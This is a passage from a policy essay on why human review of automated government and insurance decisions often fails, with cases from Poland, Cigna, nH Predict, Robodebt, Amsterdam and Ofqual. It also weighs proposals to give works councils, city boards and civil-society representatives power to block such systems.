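The five-in-six figure is the share of matches that officers rejected, but nobody seems to have checked independently whether officers also cleared people they should have investigated. Their review also can't undo what has already happened to a passenger. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search, where a human assessment may free a suspect only after the harm is done.

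Corrêa and colleagues support human review but list three familiar objections to relying on it. Reviewers may trust the software too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. Poland's job centres had all three problems, and some of their managers created a fourth.

### Managers who discouraged overrides

Polish job centres profiled unemployed people from 27 May 2014 to 15 June 2019, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020). The software used 24 questions. It filled in eight, such as those on age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The software then added up the points and put the person in one of three groups.

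People in the first group were supposed to need little help. The second group could apply for the widest range of support, while the third could get almost none in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that about 30% of unemployed people were in the third group, which included many with disabilities, chronic illnesses or addictions. They had no right to challenge the software's result or demand that a person intervene, so they depended on the counsellor to use her veto.

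The counsellor had to type a justification to use the veto, but not to accept the result. She saw a green on-screen warning that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect those records.

The law gave counsellors the final say. According to the EDPS, some local managers nevertheless discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. AlgorithmWatch found that counsellors also feared repercussions from their own supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

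Counsellors had little time to build a case for an override. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that in 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. By December of that year, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office was processing 60 to 70 people a day.

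Almost half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it but did so very rarely. The researchers later put corrections at below 4% of profiles, several times the early figure but still low.

The official override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they could change the answers instead of overriding the result. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that staff critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it openly and worked around it.

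For example, the software offered 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, or "lack of job-seeking skills" if it was hygiene. She also said she made sure that homeless people ended up in the third group whatever their score.

Such workarounds can correct a bad questionnaire, but they leave no record of the reason, and the unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked. They can also do harm by putting someone in the third group, which received the least help. Even the official veto wasn't designed only to protect people, since the ministry's handbook told staff they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between someone's attitude and his answers.

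Studies of automation bias tend to look for its cause in the reviewer's psychology. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that policy, the organisation, professional norms and technology also shape what frontline staff do. In Poland, a counsellor with no automation bias could still decide that an override wasn't worth the trouble.

Outsiders eventually ended the profiling. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then abolished the three groups. Flaszyńska notes that job centres kept a revised version of the questionnaire as an optional aid, but staff no longer had to produce a score.

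### Too little time to read the file

Nick van Terheyden, an American physician, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test wasn't medically necessary.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated refusals like this one for the news organisation ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software checked each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses the company would pay for. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

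Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 20 minutes per file, the time assumed for the reviewers in Teresa's city, the same claims would have taken 100,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting technology rather than AI, helped it pay doctors faster for routine claims, and didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

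The last point matters because van Terheyden did get his test, while a patient whose insurer refuses an operation in advance may never have it. But he still got the bill, and nothing in the reply suggests that a doctor considered his symptoms before the company sent it. A doctor who signs in 1.2 seconds can't add medical judgement to the comparison of two codes, whether or not the claim requires it.

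### Targets that reward agreement

In 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter went to a Wisconsin nursing home to recover from a shattered shoulder. A tool called nH Predict, which compares patients with similar earlier cases, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she was in severe pain and couldn't dress or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three more weeks of care.

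Ross and Herman told her story in the health news outlet STAT in 2023. Later that year they reported that managers at naviHealth, the company behind the tool, had told the employees who oversaw patients' care to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. UnitedHealth Group had bought naviHealth in 2020.

These targets came after Walter's case, but her estimated stay of 16.6 days shows how tight they were. Three percent of that is half a day, and one percent is four hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average, the employee would have to offset each patient who stayed longer than predicted with others who left earlier. She could still disagree with the software about a particular patient, but if she did so often she would miss her target.

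UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need. The company said it bases coverage on the criteria of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

That may accurately describe who signs a refusal, but it doesn't address the targets, which affect when an employee asks for a decision and what she recommends. A company could leave doctors with full authority over refusals and still pressure the staff who prepare the cases.

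A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleges that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. The company denies wrongdoing. Only a tiny share of patients appeal, and they probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate.

### Volume before accuracy

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a mistake much like the one in Teresa's case. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total, so the software spread it evenly over the year.

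Suppose a man earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging his earnings over the whole year gives A$500 per fortnight. He therefore appears to have hidden income in 13 fortnights, and he has to find old payslips to prove that he didn't.

Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. In its view, staff had the power and understanding to override the results, but management had given them the wrong goal.

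That overstates the staff's power. An employee who saw only a yearly total couldn't know what the man had earned in a given fortnight, however careful she was. Like Teresa's reviewer, she needed his payslips or a call to his employer, and volume targets made her less likely to get either.

The government at first defended the scheme as a way to recover public money and said people had a chance to correct the figures. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and stopped relying on averaging alone. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

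Better case reviews would have spared some people, but every debt based only on averaging had the same defect, so someone needed the power to stop the scheme.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The EDPS uses Poland and Robodebt to illustrate two of a dozen flawed assumptions about human oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a person in unusual cases, and others concern people, such as the belief that operators know when to step in. Deployers who make these assumptions may wrongly believe that having a staff member oversee the system is a safeguard.

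The paper proposes changes to working conditions as well as to software. The table sets its advice against the four causes.

| Cause | Remedy the EDPS proposes | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Enough time for each review, and more where the case needs judgement | Indirect |
| Targets that reward agreement | No open or implied penalty for overriding | Advice only |
| Managers who discourage overrides | Real authority to override, with clear guidance on when to use it | Advice only |
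| Volume before accuracy | Relevant information, and a role defined as preventing harm | Mixed for information, advice only for the role |

The evidence on time is indirect because it mostly shows what goes wrong under pressure. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper by Cummings on how urgent decisions can worsen automation bias, and the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment missed more conflicts when they were rushed. This suggests that more time would help, but neither source shows how many more errors a caseworker would catch with 20 minutes instead of two.

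Researchers have tested the effect of information more directly, mostly by studying explanations. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom the EDPS also cites, found that explanations can reduce overreliance if they are easy to follow, the task is hard and people have something to gain from getting it right.

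Some experimental evidence also supports training. People who run industrial processes showed less automation bias if they had seen the system fail during training. The EDPS therefore recommends teaching operators with real examples of wrong outputs. In Teresa's city, that would mean showing new caseworkers a few double wage payments before they come across one in a live file.

The two remedies most relevant to Poland and nH Predict are the least tested. None of the research in the paper compares offices that protect people who override automated decisions with offices that don't. The European Commission's hiring experiment supports the diagnosis, since professionals who took part said they put their employer's interests before fairness, but it didn't test a remedy.

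A deployer shouldn't wait for a trial before removing a ban on overrides or a target for agreeing with the software. Both contradict the purpose of a veto, and removing them costs little. Protected time is expensive, so there is more reason to measure its effect.

The EDPS also warns against using reviewers as scapegoats. If a reviewer misses an error, it wants the organisation to ask why the alert was unclear or the workload too high before blaming her. This advice should reassure cautious staff, but a deployer also needs a way to deal with a reviewer who never opens a file.

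In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that such repairs are enough. He doubts reviewers' abilities and also argues that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. The EDPS takes a similar but softer position, recommending public evaluation and approval alongside human review.

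### Could the software simply be right?

A deployer with a low override rate can reply that its reviewers rarely disagree with the software because it is rarely wrong. This is reasonable in principle, since even a perfect reviewer in Teresa's city would confirm 95% of the decisions.

The reply can be tested roughly with arithmetic. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, then

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

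If reviewers never override a correct decision, f is zero and the share of wrong decisions equals the override rate divided by d. If f is above zero, the same override rate means a smaller share of decisions were wrong.

The experiments suggested a detection rate of 40% as a starting assumption. If Poland's counsellors caught at least 40% of the software's errors with an override rate of 0.58%, the software could have been wrong about at most 1.45% of people. The equivalent limits are 8% for RisCanvi and 12.5% for VioGén.

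The Polish figure is hard to believe. Flaszyńska reports that the national audit office found that in most of the job centres it inspected, people misunderstood some of the questions, which could have put them in the wrong group. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards because its data were unreliable and its designers had adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions.

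One of those assumptions was what share of people should be in each group. Ministry documents show that officials first tuned the formula to put 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. In 2015 they changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and expected the change to affect more than a tenth of all unemployed people.

If each person had one correct group, then at least one of the two versions was wrong for each person whose group changed. Together, the versions were therefore wrong about more than 10% of people, so at least one of them was wrong about more than 5%. At a 5% error rate, an override rate of 0.58% would mean that counsellors caught fewer than 12% of the mistakes.

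This calculation is only a rough guide because the override rate may not cover the worse version, and the law never precisely defined a correct group. The vague definition also weakens the deployer's reply, since a ministry can't easily claim that its software was usually right if it moved the boundaries to suit its budget.

Many job centres were also dissatisfied with the results. In a 2016 survey of 327 of them, 44.6% said profiling didn't help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. These answers suggest that the respondents didn't believe the software was nearly always right.

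The reply is more plausible for the two Spanish systems. An error rate of 8% or 12.5% would not be especially bad, and the questionnaires already include some of the officials' own judgement. But both systems make forecasts, and a low-risk rating can be reasonable even if the prisoner later reoffends. An official may agree with a forecast after considering it carefully, or because they had nothing to compare it with.

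The EDPS is similarly cautious about VioGén, saying that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers are judging for themselves. It also cites a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks that person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

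When a system is accurate, a reviewer can seem reliable without doing anything useful. If software makes 10,000 decisions a month and 99% are right, a reviewer who approves them all will also be right 99% of the time, but 100 people will still get the wrong decision. To find out whether the reviewer would notice such errors, the deployer has to include cases whose correct answers it already knows.

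## Giving outside representatives the power to block a system

Green wants the deployer to find out whether its reviewers notice errors, and to do so before the software decides any cases. His paper examined 41 documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about Allegheny County's tool and the risk scores that American criminal courts use. Some of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful.

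Green doubted that people can do what these policies ask, and also argued that the policies let the people in charge avoid blame. After a facial recognition system in Detroit led police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief has also admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use such a system.

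### Evidence first, then a vote

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report to justify using the software. The report must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", as Green thinks police facial recognition does. It must also weigh how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. If a person will oversee the software, the agency needs evidence that people can do this, from experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and it can't use the software until the public or a democratically accountable body approves.

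Entitlement to housing benefit depends mostly on fixed rules, so Green's scheme would allow software a large role in Teresa's city if the software had proved reliable. But it can't recognise late wages, so he would probably leave the decisions with caseworkers until research showed that the software improved those decisions.

Green's conclusion about reviewers is stronger than some of the evidence supports. The judge in Dane County did better than the risk score alone would have, and Allegheny's staff often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low. But review works in some offices and fails in others, which is a good reason to make the deployer prove that review will work in its own office.

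A city council may be no better than a caseworker at judging software, and this objection is harder to answer. Councillors depend on the deployer for information, and their approval can make a bad system look respectable, which is Green's criticism of human review. He accepts that robust public participation remains an open challenge. German workplaces and American cities offer some evidence, because both have bodies that can block a system. In Germany that power belongs to workers' representatives, and in the American cities it belongs to the elected council, so neither case shows civil-society representatives holding it.

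### German works councils

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to deal with their employer, a right of co-determination over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The employer can act on such matters only if the works council agrees, according to *German Works Council Constitution Act*, Business Location Center's guide for companies.

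The right covers a wide range of software. The Act refers to equipment intended for monitoring, but according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the Federal Labour Court requires only that the equipment be suitable for monitoring. Ius Laboris, a network of employment lawyers, notes that courts have upheld the right over an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. A program that records how many files each caseworker clears would easily qualify.

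If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the Act. Each side appoints the same number of members. If the sides can't agree on an independent chair, the labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, as is likely with equal sides, they resume discussion and vote again with the chair. The majority's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides, and the employer pays the committee's costs. Either side then has two weeks to argue in court that the committee exceeded its powers.

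A works council can therefore stop an employer from acting alone, but it can block the software permanently only if the chair sides with it.

Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns that if an employer skips the process, a works council can ask a court to block the launch of an AI monitoring tool, or to suspend one already running, until the process is complete. A court may also rule that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system.

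Recent rulings have limited works councils' powers. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's challenge to an employer that had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT and issued guidelines for it. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) notes that employees used it voluntarily through their web browsers, and LexBlog adds that they used private accounts. A company version that let managers see each employee's activity would probably need the works council's agreement. In Hesse, a regional labour court held that a works council can't force a conciliation committee to rule on data protection. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) describes data protection as the usual subject of dispute when companies introduce software.

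A third ruling leaves some of the most closely managed workers without a local veto. A delivery company used an app to run its operations in several cities, with no manager on site, and riders in those cities elected works councils in 2022 and 2023. Buse's *BAG on platform work* reports that the Federal Labour Court sided with the company because a city without local management doesn't count as an establishment that can have its own works council.

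The right also protects people only as employees. A German insurer's works council could hold up claims software because the software logs employees' clicks, but it couldn't use section 87 to object that the software wrongly refuses customers' claims, so a customer like Teresa would need someone else to represent her.

GÖRG says negotiations over software typically take months and delay new technology. The governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI faster, and Covington expects some of the current rights to change. But the Federal Council, which represents Germany's states, has asked for works councils to have a stronger say over AI and employee data, according to heise online's *Digitalization & AI*. The delay is a drawback, but it also suggests that the veto has force, since an employer who could ignore the works council would have no reason to negotiate for months.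 Court rulings can't show whether the resulting agreements make decisions about workers any fairer.

### American city councils

Several American cities require their elected councils to approve surveillance technology, usually after advice from a volunteer board. Oakland, California, created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires a department that wants a new tool to report on the tool's effects, cost and record elsewhere, and on the alternatives. The commission then advises the council to adopt, modify or reject the proposed rules for using the tool. If the commission gives no advice within 90 days, the department can go to the council without it.

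The commission had some early successes. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) recounts that Oakland's police had been locating suspects with devices that imitate phone masts since 2006, but first explained them in public ten years later, at a commission meeting. The commission drafted a policy requiring police to get a warrant, and the council adopted it. The commission also found that there was a little-known agreement with ICE, the federal immigration agency, and the council ended that agreement. In 2021 the city banned predictive policing in amendments that, according to the digital rights group EFF, the commission had sponsored.

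The commission has had less success with licence-plate readers, cameras whose software checks passing cars against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. A false match can be dangerous. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in a neighbouring county drew their guns on Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, and his brother after a camera wrongly identified their rental car as stolen.

In February 2021 the commission advised suspending Oakland's readers for two years because the police hadn't produced the required audits. A council committee instead told the police to hand over the records, and the police then admitted they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. In 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a contract with the camera company Flock Safety, and a council committee also rejected it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025).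 Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reports that the full council approved the expansion 7–1 a month later. Two commissioners had resigned in frustration, according to Hoodline (2025).

San Diego's volunteer Privacy Advisory Board advised the city council to stop using license plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report (*PAB Review and Recommendation*, 2025). The council voted 5 to 3 to keep the readers, along with 53 other technologies (KPBS, *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*, 2025). In November 2026, it voted unanimously to withdraw the police's permission to use Flock's readers. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) links the timing of that vote to news that police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic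 violence victim.

The board had given its advice a year earlier, so the advice alone wasn't enough. The scandal and growing fear of immigration raids changed several councillors' minds, and the annual review gave them a chance to act. The council kept dozens of other tools, which suggests that a yearly vote doesn't lead to a general ban.

Elected councillors can also fail to act on what they know. In Seattle, an outside audit found that many police rules for surveillance cameras were unwritten, informal or still in draft. South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026) reports that the councillor who oversees the police said he had known about the draft policies since mid-2024. The mayor went ahead with more cameras and promised to carry out most of the audit's recommendations within about six months.

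This record supports part of Green's proposal. A public vote puts responsibility on named politicians, who can change their minds, but it doesn't ensure that they study the evidence first.

### Designing a system veto

A veto before purchase costs the city least, because the city has spent little and signed nothing, but nobody yet knows how the software will perform on local cases. Before launch, the city can test it on old files. By renewal, the city has real results, but staff depend on the system and the vendor has a contract. San Diego's cameras are still up because they are tied to a separate streetlight contract, and the city has to negotiate their removal.

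Software also changes between votes. *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* (Abramsky, 2026) notes that many surveillance contracts let companies update their software without local approval. Teresa's city should therefore approve the software before launch, for one year at a time, and require a new vote if an update changes whom it suspends. The purchase contract should let the city leave without penalty if a vote fails.

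A veto can also block only part of a system. Berkeley's council renewed its license plate readers for a year but refused to add drones, more fixed cameras or investigative software, according to KTVU's *Berkeley renews Flock but blocks significant expansion of network*.

The number of votes needed to block a system matters as much as the timing. Suppose each of a board's nine members would object to a harmful system 60% of the time and to a sound one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

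| Votes needed to block | Harmful systems blocked | Sound systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Over 99% | 61% |
| 3 of 9 | 97% | 5% |
| 5 of 9 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 9 of 9 | 1% | Almost none |

Real members wouldn't judge independently, so the differences between voting thresholds would be smaller. Still, letting any single member block a system is reckless, and requiring unanimity makes the veto nearly useless. A sensible compromise is to let three members pause a system but require five to block it.

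These thresholds should be a share of the filled seats. After two resignations in January 2026, Berkeley's police oversight board had four of its nine seats filled, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026). Four members could not meet a threshold of five votes, a majority of the full board.

A deadline stops the board from blocking a system by doing nothing. Oakland's 90-day limit is reasonable, but the period should start only when the deployer has handed over everything the board needs. Otherwise, a department could avoid a veto by withholding documents until the deadline passed. Hofer spent two years asking Oakland's police for records about plate readers, and was told to file a public records request even though he chaired an official commission.

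An elected council could have the power to override the board. If a simple majority is enough, the board can do little more than advise the council and briefly delay it, because the councillors who want the software have the votes to override the veto. A two-thirds requirement would have made no difference in Oakland, where the vote was 7–1, but it would have stopped the plate readers in San Diego in December 2025, when the vote was 5–3.

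Whether a system continues or stops by default also matters. According to KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026), San Diego's mayor could veto a resolution to ban license plate readers, and the council would then need six votes to override him. Five of the nine councillors could therefore have opposed them and still lost. If permission expired each year, supporters would need to find the votes to renew it.

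A board also needs someone who understands the software. German law treats an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, so the employer can't argue that the council doesn't need one. Oakland's commissioners had no lawyer or investigator of their own, and Hofer came to doubt that the model could work without an inspector general. Seattle's audit cost about $233,000. That is roughly an eighth of the yearly cost of San Diego's plate readers, which is $2 million according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Proper advice is therefore affordable for a large system but perhaps not for a small one.

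### Choosing and removing representatives

Employees elect their works council, so it is clear whom it represents. In a company with several sites, each site's delegates to the central works council have as many votes as there are employees on their site's voting list. Benefit claimants have no such list. People move on and off benefits, many claimants would rather not identify themselves, and most don't belong to a tenants' association.

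Cities usually appoint these representatives. KPBS's *San Diego City Council creates privacy board to oversee surveillance technologies* (2022) describes a board of nine volunteers whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms. The board reserves places for a lawyer, an auditor, a computer security specialist and others with relevant expertise. At least four members must come from organisations that serve groups that have historically been surveilled disproportionately, such as immigrants and religious minorities. Board members serve two-year terms, for up to eight years in a row.

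The reserved places are a good idea, but the mayor also runs the departments that the board examines. In Oakland, the seven district councillors, the at-large councillor and the mayor each choose one member. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that two of the nine seats were empty that September. In Teresa's city, tenants' groups and welfare charities could nominate candidates and the council could choose among them. If the council left a seat empty for more than two months, the nominating group's first choice should take it automatically.

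Removing a representative should be possible but difficult. In Germany, a labour court can remove a member of the central works council for a grave breach of duty at the request of the employer, a union in the company, the council itself or a quarter of the workforce. The employer can't remove a member just for voting against its wishes. *German Works Council Chairman Ousted for Data Leak* (2026) reports that a court in Hesse expelled a works council chairman who had sent sensitive personnel data to private email addresses after a warning.

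Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because people who understand surveillance tend to work in the field. Hofer ran a civil-rights organisation while he chaired Oakland's commission, and in 2021 he sued the city over the plate readers, saying he was acting as an individual and as the organisation's director. Another commissioner worked for Facebook. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove much of the expertise, so members should instead declare their employers and funders, and abstain from votes on a vendor that pays them or a case they are fighting in court.

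Money creates a similar problem. Unpaid boards favour people with spare time, and Oakland's volunteers were exhausted by 2021. Paid members and the board's budget for experts would need the same protection as the panel for single cases.

Confidentiality can keep a board from learning what it needs or from explaining what it has learned. German works council members may not reveal business secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential, even after they leave office, but they can discuss these secrets with one another and in front of the conciliation committee. Oakland's ordinance forbids the city to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance*. Voice of San Diego's *Council Approves Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* reports that San Diego's 2020 draft let the city withhold information to protect "legitimate security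 interests", wording that campaigners called too vague.

The German approach suits fraud software better, because publishing every rule would help people cheat. But a tenants' representative who has seen the rules in secret can't fully explain to other tenants why she voted to approve them, and they may suspect that the city has won her over.

### Should civil-society representatives have a veto?

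The strongest argument for a system veto is that it gives outside representatives bargaining power. A welfare-rights adviser is independent of the deployer and may know about problems such as late wages. She could point them out without a veto, but the city could ignore her. A board that can block the launch can demand that caseworkers check payslips first. Oakland's police could ignore an advisory commission's requests for years, whereas a works council in Germany can ask a court to suspend the employer's software.

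Nobody elected the tenants' association, and taxpayers and tenants who have never joined a group also have an interest in housing benefit. This is a good argument against a final veto. It is weaker against a suspensive veto, because elected councillors can still approve the software after discussing its faults and deciding in public whether to overrule the people affected.

Both the organisations that use automated systems and the groups that oppose them could capture a board with veto power. The law firm Luther's newsletter *Sondernewsletter Betriebsratswahlen 2022* advises German employers to encourage suitable employees to join the works council, partly because so many software projects need its approval. A city might prefer charities that depend on its grants, while a campaigning organisation could fill the board with people who would reject any software. Fixed terms and several nominating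 groups make capture by either side harder but can't rule it out.

A veto holder can also use delay to win an unrelated concession. A tenants' association might refuse to approve the benefit software until the city repairs a housing estate. The repairs may be overdue, but they don't affect whether the software works. If the rules listed the grounds for a veto, such as a high error rate, unequal treatment or a missing way to appeal, a court or an independent chair could dismiss such a refusal. Germany's conciliation committee does a similar job, though it can take months.

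The most serious drawback is that a board may block a useful system. San Diego's police say their cameras have helped solve 941 cases since 2023. That figure doesn't show how many cases they would have solved without the cameras, but they probably wouldn't have solved all of them.

Teresa's city can roughly estimate the harm of blocking the software. Suppose all 10,000 monthly decisions are suspensions, and the city would find none of the overpayments without the software. At the earlier values of 100 units of harm for a wrongful suspension and 20 for an overpayment, the software causes 50,000 units of harm a month and prevents 190,000. Blocking it would leave the city worse off by 140,000 units a month.

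The board would do better to approve the software on condition that it never suspends anyone for double wages that follow a month without pay. Based on the earlier figures of 160 wrong suspensions and 40 correct ones, this condition would prevent 16,000 units of harm a month and allow 800 in overpayments.

The tenants' representatives might reject the values themselves. If they thought a wrongful suspension was more than 19 times as bad as an overpayment, rather than five times, they would be right to block the software altogether unless the city fixed it. No test of the software can settle that disagreement, so the council should have to vote on it.

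## Civil-society representatives as advisers, monitors and complainants

Most civil-society representatives who deal with automated decisions have no veto, so they need to persuade somebody else to stop a system. They advise a deployer before it adopts software, monitor the software in use, or complain to a regulator after the software has done harm.

### Amsterdam's Participation Council

The Participation Council advised Amsterdam on welfare. Its 15 members included people on benefits and advocates who worked with them. In autumn 2021, city staff showed the council the plans for Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city shelved the model two years later.

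Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that members of the Participation Council distrusted the city's plan to score welfare applicants with an algorithm from the start, and remained unconvinced after two more meetings. The city took some of their advice, using fewer facts about each applicant in the score and leaving out some that could cause bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

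The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system.

The city's entry in the Dutch government's public register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, also answered the charge of disproportion. It argued that the model chose cases better than staff did, so fewer people would face a needless investigation. An employee would check each flag before an investigation began. The pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, didn't support the city's argument that the model chose better.

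The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after the Participation Council's letter. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify a heavily biased algorithm. The test results therefore stopped Smart Check, while the Council's advice mainly changed its inputs. The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000, or some €335 per application in the pilot.

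Stopping the software didn't end the discrimination. Caseworkers went back to choosing the cases, and the city had already found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model was in the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

Elected councillors could have weighed these arguments, but they heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. If the city had been required to send them the Participation Council's objection, they would have had a year to debate it.

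Deployers can also make advice look like approval. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from the city's openresearch.amsterdam, presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". It mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked it to.

Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later the city set up a smaller advisory council. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the council can give advice on plans and projects whether or not the city asks. The city must give the council the information it needs and expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time,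 normally within six weeks. The city may ignore late advice, and the ordinance doesn't require it to reply in writing.

### The experts who advised on exam grades

Ofqual had an external advisory group for the algorithm that set England's exam grades after the coronavirus pandemic closed schools in 2020. Ofqual's *Minutes Emergency Board Meeting* (2020) slightly qualify the EDPS's view that the group was powerless. In May the board left the final decisions to one of Ofqual's executive directors, "in discussion with" the group's chair, Mike Cresswell. This gave him some influence, but he also sat on Ofqual's board. The minutes record no role for the other advisers in those decisions.

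Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* quotes Ofqual's description of the group, which first met in early April and included independent statisticians and assessment experts. Its members were specialists rather than representatives of students. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) complained in a letter that too few of them were independent of government and the exam regulators.

The society offered two statisticians, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The society thought this would stop them from commenting on the chosen model for years. Ofqual (2020) replied that the agreement covered only confidential information and that members could discuss the model once Ofqual published it. The two sides also disagreed about whether Ofqual had properly answered the society's concerns, and the statisticians never joined.

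The society had been asking since April how the model would handle schools whose results varied from year to year and uncertain rankings, especially for students in the middle of a class. After Ofqual published the model, the society still couldn't see that it had dealt with these problems.

After a public outcry, all four UK nations reissued grades based on what schools had originally submitted. A later review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found limited agreement among professional statisticians about the methods used across the UK. It also found that people had reviewed few individual results before students received them, because the exam bodies expected appeals to correct mistakes.

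Two more statisticians might not have prevented this. The regulator thought public confidence in any model would have been hard to win in the circumstances. But an adviser who can't criticise a bad decision has little influence over a deployer that ignores her. The confidentiality agreement in Teresa's city should state exactly what advisers must keep secret and allow them to publish their disagreement with a system once the city has announced it.

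### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

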